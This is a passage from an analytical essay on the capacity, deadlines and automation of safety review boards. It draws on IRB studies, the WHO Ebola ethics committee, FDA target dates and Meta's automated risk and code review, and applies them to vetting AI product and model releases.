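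Comparing teams by how often they refer can mislead managers when the numbers are small. Suppose teams refer 10% of their releases on average, and one team has referred only 2 out of 50. A team with an underlying referral rate of 10% would refer 2 or fewer about 11% of the time, so in a company with 20 such teams, about two would look this reluctant to refer by chance.

The rate becomes much more useful next to the two kinds of error. The figures for these two teams are invented:

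| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 100 | 100 |
| Referred | 40 | 4 |
| Referrals that needed review | 6 | 4 |
| Unreferred releases audited | 15 | 24 |
| Misclassified releases found | 0 | 3 |

Team A refers too much, because 34 of its 40 referrals didn't need review. Its members may be afraid of blame or may not understand the questions, and talking with them about a few of the 34 should show which. Team B's referrals all needed review, but an audit of 24 of its unreferred releases found errors in 3. At that rate, about 12 of its 96 unreferred releases should have gone to a reviewer. The sample is small, and the true error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%, so the company should audit more of Team B's unreferred releases before drawing conclusions.

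The company should use these figures to choose where to audit and whom to train, but not set targets for them, because a team with a target of 10% could meet it by referring its safest products.

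## Adding review capacity, deadlines and automation

Even when staff refer the right cases, a board can be too slow or too hurried to handle them well. To address this, a company can hire more reviewers, reorganise those it has, set them deadlines, limit their workload or hand some of their decisions to software.

### Spare capacity and shared queues

A small increase in capacity can greatly shorten delays at a board that is nearly full. In the earlier queueing model, if a board can review 10 cases a week and receives 9.5, cases take two weeks on average. If it could review 10.5, they would take one week.

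The same effect occurred in reverse at the University of California, San Diego. *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board performance* (Fontanesi, Magit and colleagues, 2018) examined about 8,200 IRB applications from 2013 to 2016. New applications per full-time employee rose only from 69 to 72, but the median time for the staff's part of the review rose from 13 days to 25. The queueing model gives a rise of that size if staff were about 92% busy at the start and 96% at the end, though nobody measured how busy they were. Applicants withdrew 9 applications in 2013 and 43 in 2014, largely because commercial trials had missed their deadlines.

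Hiring would have removed only some of this delay. Other bodies at the university, such as the radiation safety committee, added a median of 36 days after the IRB approved a study. One of the IRB's committees took longer than the others to review large commercial trials because its members repeated a scientific review the FDA had already done. The difference disappeared after the university trained that committee and showed its chair how it compared with the others. A company with a slow safety board should therefore look for duplicated work before it hires more reviewers.

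Cases also get finished sooner when reviewers share a queue. Suppose two reviewers can each handle 5 cases a week and each receives 4.5. A case takes two weeks on average with separate queues but just over one week with a shared queue, because neither reviewer sits idle while the other has a backlog. The gain depends on each reviewer being able to handle the other's cases, so a specialist in medical products and a specialist in cyberattacks would gain much less.

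Texas A&M University combined its ethics boards into one. According to *Streamlining IRB Process*, monthly submissions then doubled from 150 to 300, while processing time fell from 17 days to 2. The university also introduced electronic submission and appointed staff to check studies before review, so the merger can't explain all of the improvement.

The kind of case a board receives may matter more than how it is organised. In *Operational Characteristics of Institutional Review Boards (IRBs) in the United States*, Nesom, Petrof and Moore asked 55 IRB directors 77 questions and looked for what predicted speed and efficiency. The strongest predictor was how much biomedical research a board tended to receive, especially drug studies. A survey with more questions than respondents can easily produce some links by chance, but this one is plausible. A company comparing two safety boards should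 therefore compare them on similar cases, since a board that sees mostly office software may look efficient for that reason alone.

New referrals will use up some of the extra capacity. If a faster board halves the burden of referring for the engineer facing a launch, from 20 units to 10, the engineer's threshold falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the board receives cases it didn't see before. These are all above the company's own threshold of 0.25%, so they are worth reviewing. A persistent queue therefore doesn't prove that hiring more reviewers was a mistake.

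### The World Health Organization's Ebola committee

The ethics committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) has 27 members and normally meets once a month. During the West African Ebola epidemic, it had to decide quickly on trials of untested drugs and vaccines. Alirol, Kuesel and colleagues (2017), in *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies*, give the average number of working days it took over new studies:

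| Stage | Full committee | Expedited review |
|---|---|---|
| From complete submission to first decision | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| From first decision to the WHO study officer's reply | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| From that reply to final approval | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Whole process | 18.8 | 14 |

The times for the individual stages add up to more than the total time, presumably because the committee approved some studies immediately. The full committee's slowest first decision took 12 working days.

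Before the studies arrived, the committee held a session to tell members which drugs and vaccines researchers were likely to test and in what conditions. It also set up a sub-committee of members with relevant experience, who volunteered to read submissions at short notice and join unscheduled meetings. They held four meetings and many teleconferences in addition to the monthly meetings. Members began reading each submission when it came in, without waiting for missing documents, and the chair and staff helped researchers simplify the information they gave to participants.

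Once the committee could meet on demand, expedited studies got a first decision only 1.4 days sooner than those reviewed by the full committee. The committee often couldn't approve a study immediately because the plan was inconsistent, information was missing or the consent documents were too complicated. More than a third of the time to approval was spent waiting for the study's staff to reply.

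Three things made the committee's task easier than a busy safety board's. It reviewed only 24 new studies and 22 amended ones between August 2014 and April 2016, or about two a month. Independent scientists had already approved each study before the committee saw it. The clock started only when a submission was complete. The sub-committee had no lay member, which an American IRB couldn't copy for a full-board review because the Common Rule requires a non-scientist at the meeting.

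The method suits frontier AI models better than product features, because model releases are few and planned. An advisory group could learn about a model's expected abilities before testing begins and read each result as it arrives, instead of receiving a complete report a few days before the launch.

A board with many cases can hold frequent regular meetings. WCG, which sells ethics reviews, claims in *How Long Does IRB Approval Take* that central boards like its own meet several times a day, while university boards often meet weekly or monthly.

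### One board for many sites

When a trial runs at 30 hospitals, 30 ethics boards may review the same plan. The NIH has required a single IRB for the multi-site studies it funds since 2018, and the revised Common Rule has a similar requirement. The strongest argument for this was efficiency, but there is also a safety argument. When many boards review one study, each can assume that another has read the plan closely. Jerry Menikoff suggested in 2010 that responsibility then spreads among the boards and participants may face more risk, according to *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model*.

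Central review has cut approval times substantially in some trials. The Institute for Progress (IFP) cites a trial of flu vaccines for heart patients in which sites that used a central board got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days for other sites. The sites using the central board also reported higher initial costs and more administrative work. Some formally gave up their review but still did part of it, much as local boards did with the National Cancer Institute's central IRB two decades earlier.

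*Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a children's medical device trial in which the shared board took 11 months to approve the first hospital. Later hospitals then got approval in about a month each, compared with an average of two months in a study of industry trials. A hospital that joined in the second year would have saved about a month by using the shared board, but one that was ready at the start would have been approved much sooner by its own board.

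Sharing a board also creates new work, because someone has to collect local information from every hospital, such as state laws and who will obtain consent, and pass it to the central board. IREx, a web platform for this purpose, had more than 400 people registered as managers of individual studies, according to *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)*. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review* reports that research teams on a national trials network were often unprepared for this work and found it hard to learn, but that teams who had done it before were measurably better at it.

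It is unclear whether the policy has saved time overall. Many investigators and research offices feel that it has moved the burden or even increased it, and *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* notes that institutions lack the systems to test whether studies now start sooner.

IFP wants to go further and let federally funded researchers choose any board that meets the federal rules. It argues that competition would make boards faster, and that an outside board has less reason to favour a university's star researchers. But researchers would have a reason to choose the board that asks the fewest questions. One of the three independent boards that GAO tested approved a fictitious medical device that GAO had invented. An AI company that let launch teams pick their reviewer would take the same risk.

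A shared review could work well for an AI product that many customers use. One board could test whether the appointment tool ranks patients fairly, and each hospital could then answer a short form about local matters such as whether a nurse checks low rankings the same day. If each hospital reviewed the whole tool, most would repeat the same tests, and a hospital without the expertise would probably rely on the others. Any flaw the shared review missed would reach every hospital, so it should take longer than a single hospital's review would.

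### What happens when time runs out

A review deadline needs a rule for what happens if the board misses it. US drug regulation has different rules for trials and sales. A company can begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. When the company later applies to sell the drug, the FDA has a target date for its decision, but the company still needs approval if the FDA misses that date.

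Default approval is easier to defend for trials because other protections remain. An IRB must still approve the trial, early trials involve few people, and the FDA can stop one that has already begun.

Target dates can affect decisions even if nothing happens automatically when they pass. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a target date later had more safety problems, including more withdrawals by manufacturers and more of the FDA's strongest warnings. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that the difference was not statistically significant after corrections. Carpenter's group defended the main finding. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues reported in the *American Journal of Political Science* that approvals bunched before the deadlines and that drugs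 approved then had more safety problems.

Haste is one explanation, but difficult applications also tend to take the longest, so the drugs approved just before the deadline may have been riskier to begin with. The 1992 law that introduced the targets also charged drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. A safety board that gets a deadline but no extra staff may therefore be under more pressure than the FDA was.

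The right default for an AI release depends on how much harm the release could do before anyone could stop it. As an invented example, suppose a release has a 2% chance of being dangerous, the board would catch 80% of dangerous releases, and each week of waiting costs the company 10 units.

| | Harm if dangerous | Loss a review prevents on average | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
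| Feature the company can switch off within hours | 100 | 1.6 | About one day |
| Model the company publishes for anyone to download | 5,000 | 80 | Eight weeks |

If the board misses its deadline, a release that can be withdrawn should usually go ahead, but a downloadable model should wait, because nobody can recall the copies other people already have.

Default approval should depend on whether the company can undo the harm, not on whether it can withdraw the software. Engineers could switch off the appointment tool in a minute, but that wouldn't help a patient whose cancer appointment came three months late. Harm also lasts longer when nobody notices it, so default approval is safe only for products that somebody is monitoring.

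Each default gives someone a bad incentive. Under default approval, a launch team gains by sending an incomplete form and answering questions slowly until time runs out. The company can prevent this by starting the clock only when the submission is complete, as WHO did in its figures, and stopping it while the team owes an answer. Under default refusal, reviewers who fear blame can let the deadline pass, and nobody can later accuse them of approving anything. To prevent that, unfinished cases could go at the deadline to a named executive, who must sign a decision to approve the case, refuse it or give the board a fixed number of extra days.

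### Limiting how much each reviewer takes on

A deadline protects the people waiting for a decision, and a limit on each reviewer's workload protects its quality. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) starts from the condition that the number of submissions multiplied by the reviewer time each needs must not exceed the time reviewers have.

If submissions grow by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays an overload by only 2.6 years. Naito writes mainly about institutions that anyone can submit to, such as patent offices. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and trade press linked the surge to AI drafting tools.

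A company's staff can't grow that suddenly, but AI tools can increase how much each person produces. At Meta, code changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth (Nagappan, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). Over the same period, the share of changes that got a timely review fell.

Naito proposes a cap on review time, for example 100 hours a week for a group of examiners. Work that doesn't fit under the cap waits until the next week. The institution would plot past workloads against past errors and set the cap below the point where errors begin to rise. It would also occasionally plant errors in submissions to check that reviewers still find them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) propose similar controls in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government on groups of AI agents. They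 would set a maximum load for each reviewer and add a delay for submissions when the load exceeds it.

The cap doesn't shorten the queue. If submissions keep exceeding it, the backlog keeps growing. The advantage is that managers can see a growing backlog, whereas they may never notice that reviewers have started to skim.

To reduce the backlog, Naito would make anyone who exceeds a normal allowance, or sends an unusually long and complicated submission, spend time waiting in person for each one. A fee wouldn't work as well, because rich applicants could simply pay it. In the proposal's calculations, which use assumed figures, the scheme postpones overload by a median of three years longer than better supervision alone. Most of that advantage disappears if people learn to get around the scheme within about six years. They would probably try, given that after the European Patent Office began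 charging more for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

Requiring referrers to spend their own time on each referral could help a safety board more than it helps a patent office. Adding 4 units to the burden of a referral, perhaps two hours spent writing down what might go wrong, raises the threshold of the engineer with no deadline from 0.05% to the company's 0.25%. It raises the threshold of the engineer facing a launch only from 1% to 1.2%. Making every referral wait an extra week instead would hardly affect the first engineer and would give the second an even stronger reason not to refer. A tester who reports a possible danger in a frontier model should face neither the extra work nor the extra wait.

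Testing a board with planted errors also takes spare capacity. If a board that can review 10 cases a week already receives 9.5, adding three planted cases every ten weeks raises the average time per case from two weeks to five. A company should therefore reduce an overloaded board's caseload before testing it this way.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

For years, teams of people at Meta checked new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before release to see whether they might violate privacy, harm children or spread false information. In May 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) cited internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team would then check for itself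 that it had met the requirements.

The questionnaire resembles the routing questions described earlier, but in most cases it replaces the reviewer instead of choosing one. People would still review projects with new kinds of risk and those whose teams asked for more feedback, but Meta would no longer require human review by default.

Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and it audited the automated decisions. But its documents showed that it was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people and violent content, which made the low-risk category seem broader than its statement did. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automation could cut duplicated work but would need human checks.

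Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most engineers and product managers aren't privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger also said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. In the threshold model, such engineers refer too little. Meta was letting them decide whether to ask for a human reviewer, which makes its audits especially important. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, argue on behalf of EPIC, a privacy group, that AI isn't suited to assessing these risks at all.

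In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer, told staff that replacing individual manual reviews with a more consistent automated process had given "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes", according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). In March 2026, Meta's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) reported that the company does tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. It described AI that fills in standard forms, which had often taken experts hours, and identifies which requirements apply. These uses are much less contentious than instant approval because a person can still correct the form.

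Protti's claim of better accuracy is hard to assess without knowing which mistakes the system makes. As with the trauma teams' miss rates, the useful figure is the share of dangerous releases the software approved, not its overall accuracy.

Automating 90% of cases may also save less than 90% of staff time. Suppose a company reviews 900 simple cases that take half an hour each and 100 difficult ones that take 10 hours each. Automating the simple ones removes 90% of the cases but only 450 of the 1,450 hours, or 31%. If the company then dismissed half of its reviewers, the rest would have 725 hours to do 1,000 hours of work.

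Meta's separate programme of AI content moderation illustrates how averages can hide a problem. In November 2026, staff told the Guardian that the AI often misunderstood nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that some moderation teams were half their former size. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes Meta's reply that its newest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true if the AI does better on common cases in English and worse on rare cases in other languages. An automated safety reviewer with the same weakness might approve the appointment tool without noticing how it treats patients who write in poor English.

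### Automated review of code

Meta has published much better figures on RADAR, its system for reviewing code changes. RADAR first checks who or what wrote a change and whether that kind of change is eligible. It then applies fixed rules, a statistical risk score, a review by a language model and a final set of tests. It merges changes that pass every stage into Meta's software. Nagappan reports that RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. When Meta relaxed the risk limit from the safest quarter of changes to the safest half, RADAR's approval rate rose to about 60%. The typical review became 35% shorter.

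Engineers had to reverse RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed changes caused a fiftieth as many production incidents. These ratios are weak evidence of whether RADAR reviews better than a person, because it handles only low-risk changes, which should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. Meta could test this by randomly assigning some eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the two groups.

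Code is also unusually easy to check. Reid and colleagues point out that AI agents do well in software partly because a program can test the result and errors show up quickly. A faulty code change may crash a service within the hour, and engineers then reverse it. But a product that treats some patients unfairly can run for a year without anyone connecting it to a bad outcome, so a safety board would get far less of the feedback Meta uses to adjust RADAR's limit.

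Software can help a board without approving anything. The San Diego researchers trained a program to predict which ethics applications would take unusually long. On 3,828 later applications, it picked out 88% of those that were very slow in staff review and 93% of those that were very slow in committee. Fontanesi and colleagues suggest giving such studies a separate route so that they take less time away from others. A mistake here delays someone by a few days. But the program doesn't predict danger, and one of the signs it relies on is having a junior researcher in charge. A university that used it to decide which studies deserved suspicion would therefore treat newcomers unfairly.

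Before letting software approve releases, a company could run it alongside its human reviewers for a year without acting on its answers, then count the dangerous releases it would have approved. If the reviewers found 20 dangerous releases and the software flagged all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. The company also couldn't count dangers that both the software and the reviewers missed, so it would need to include releases with planted faults.
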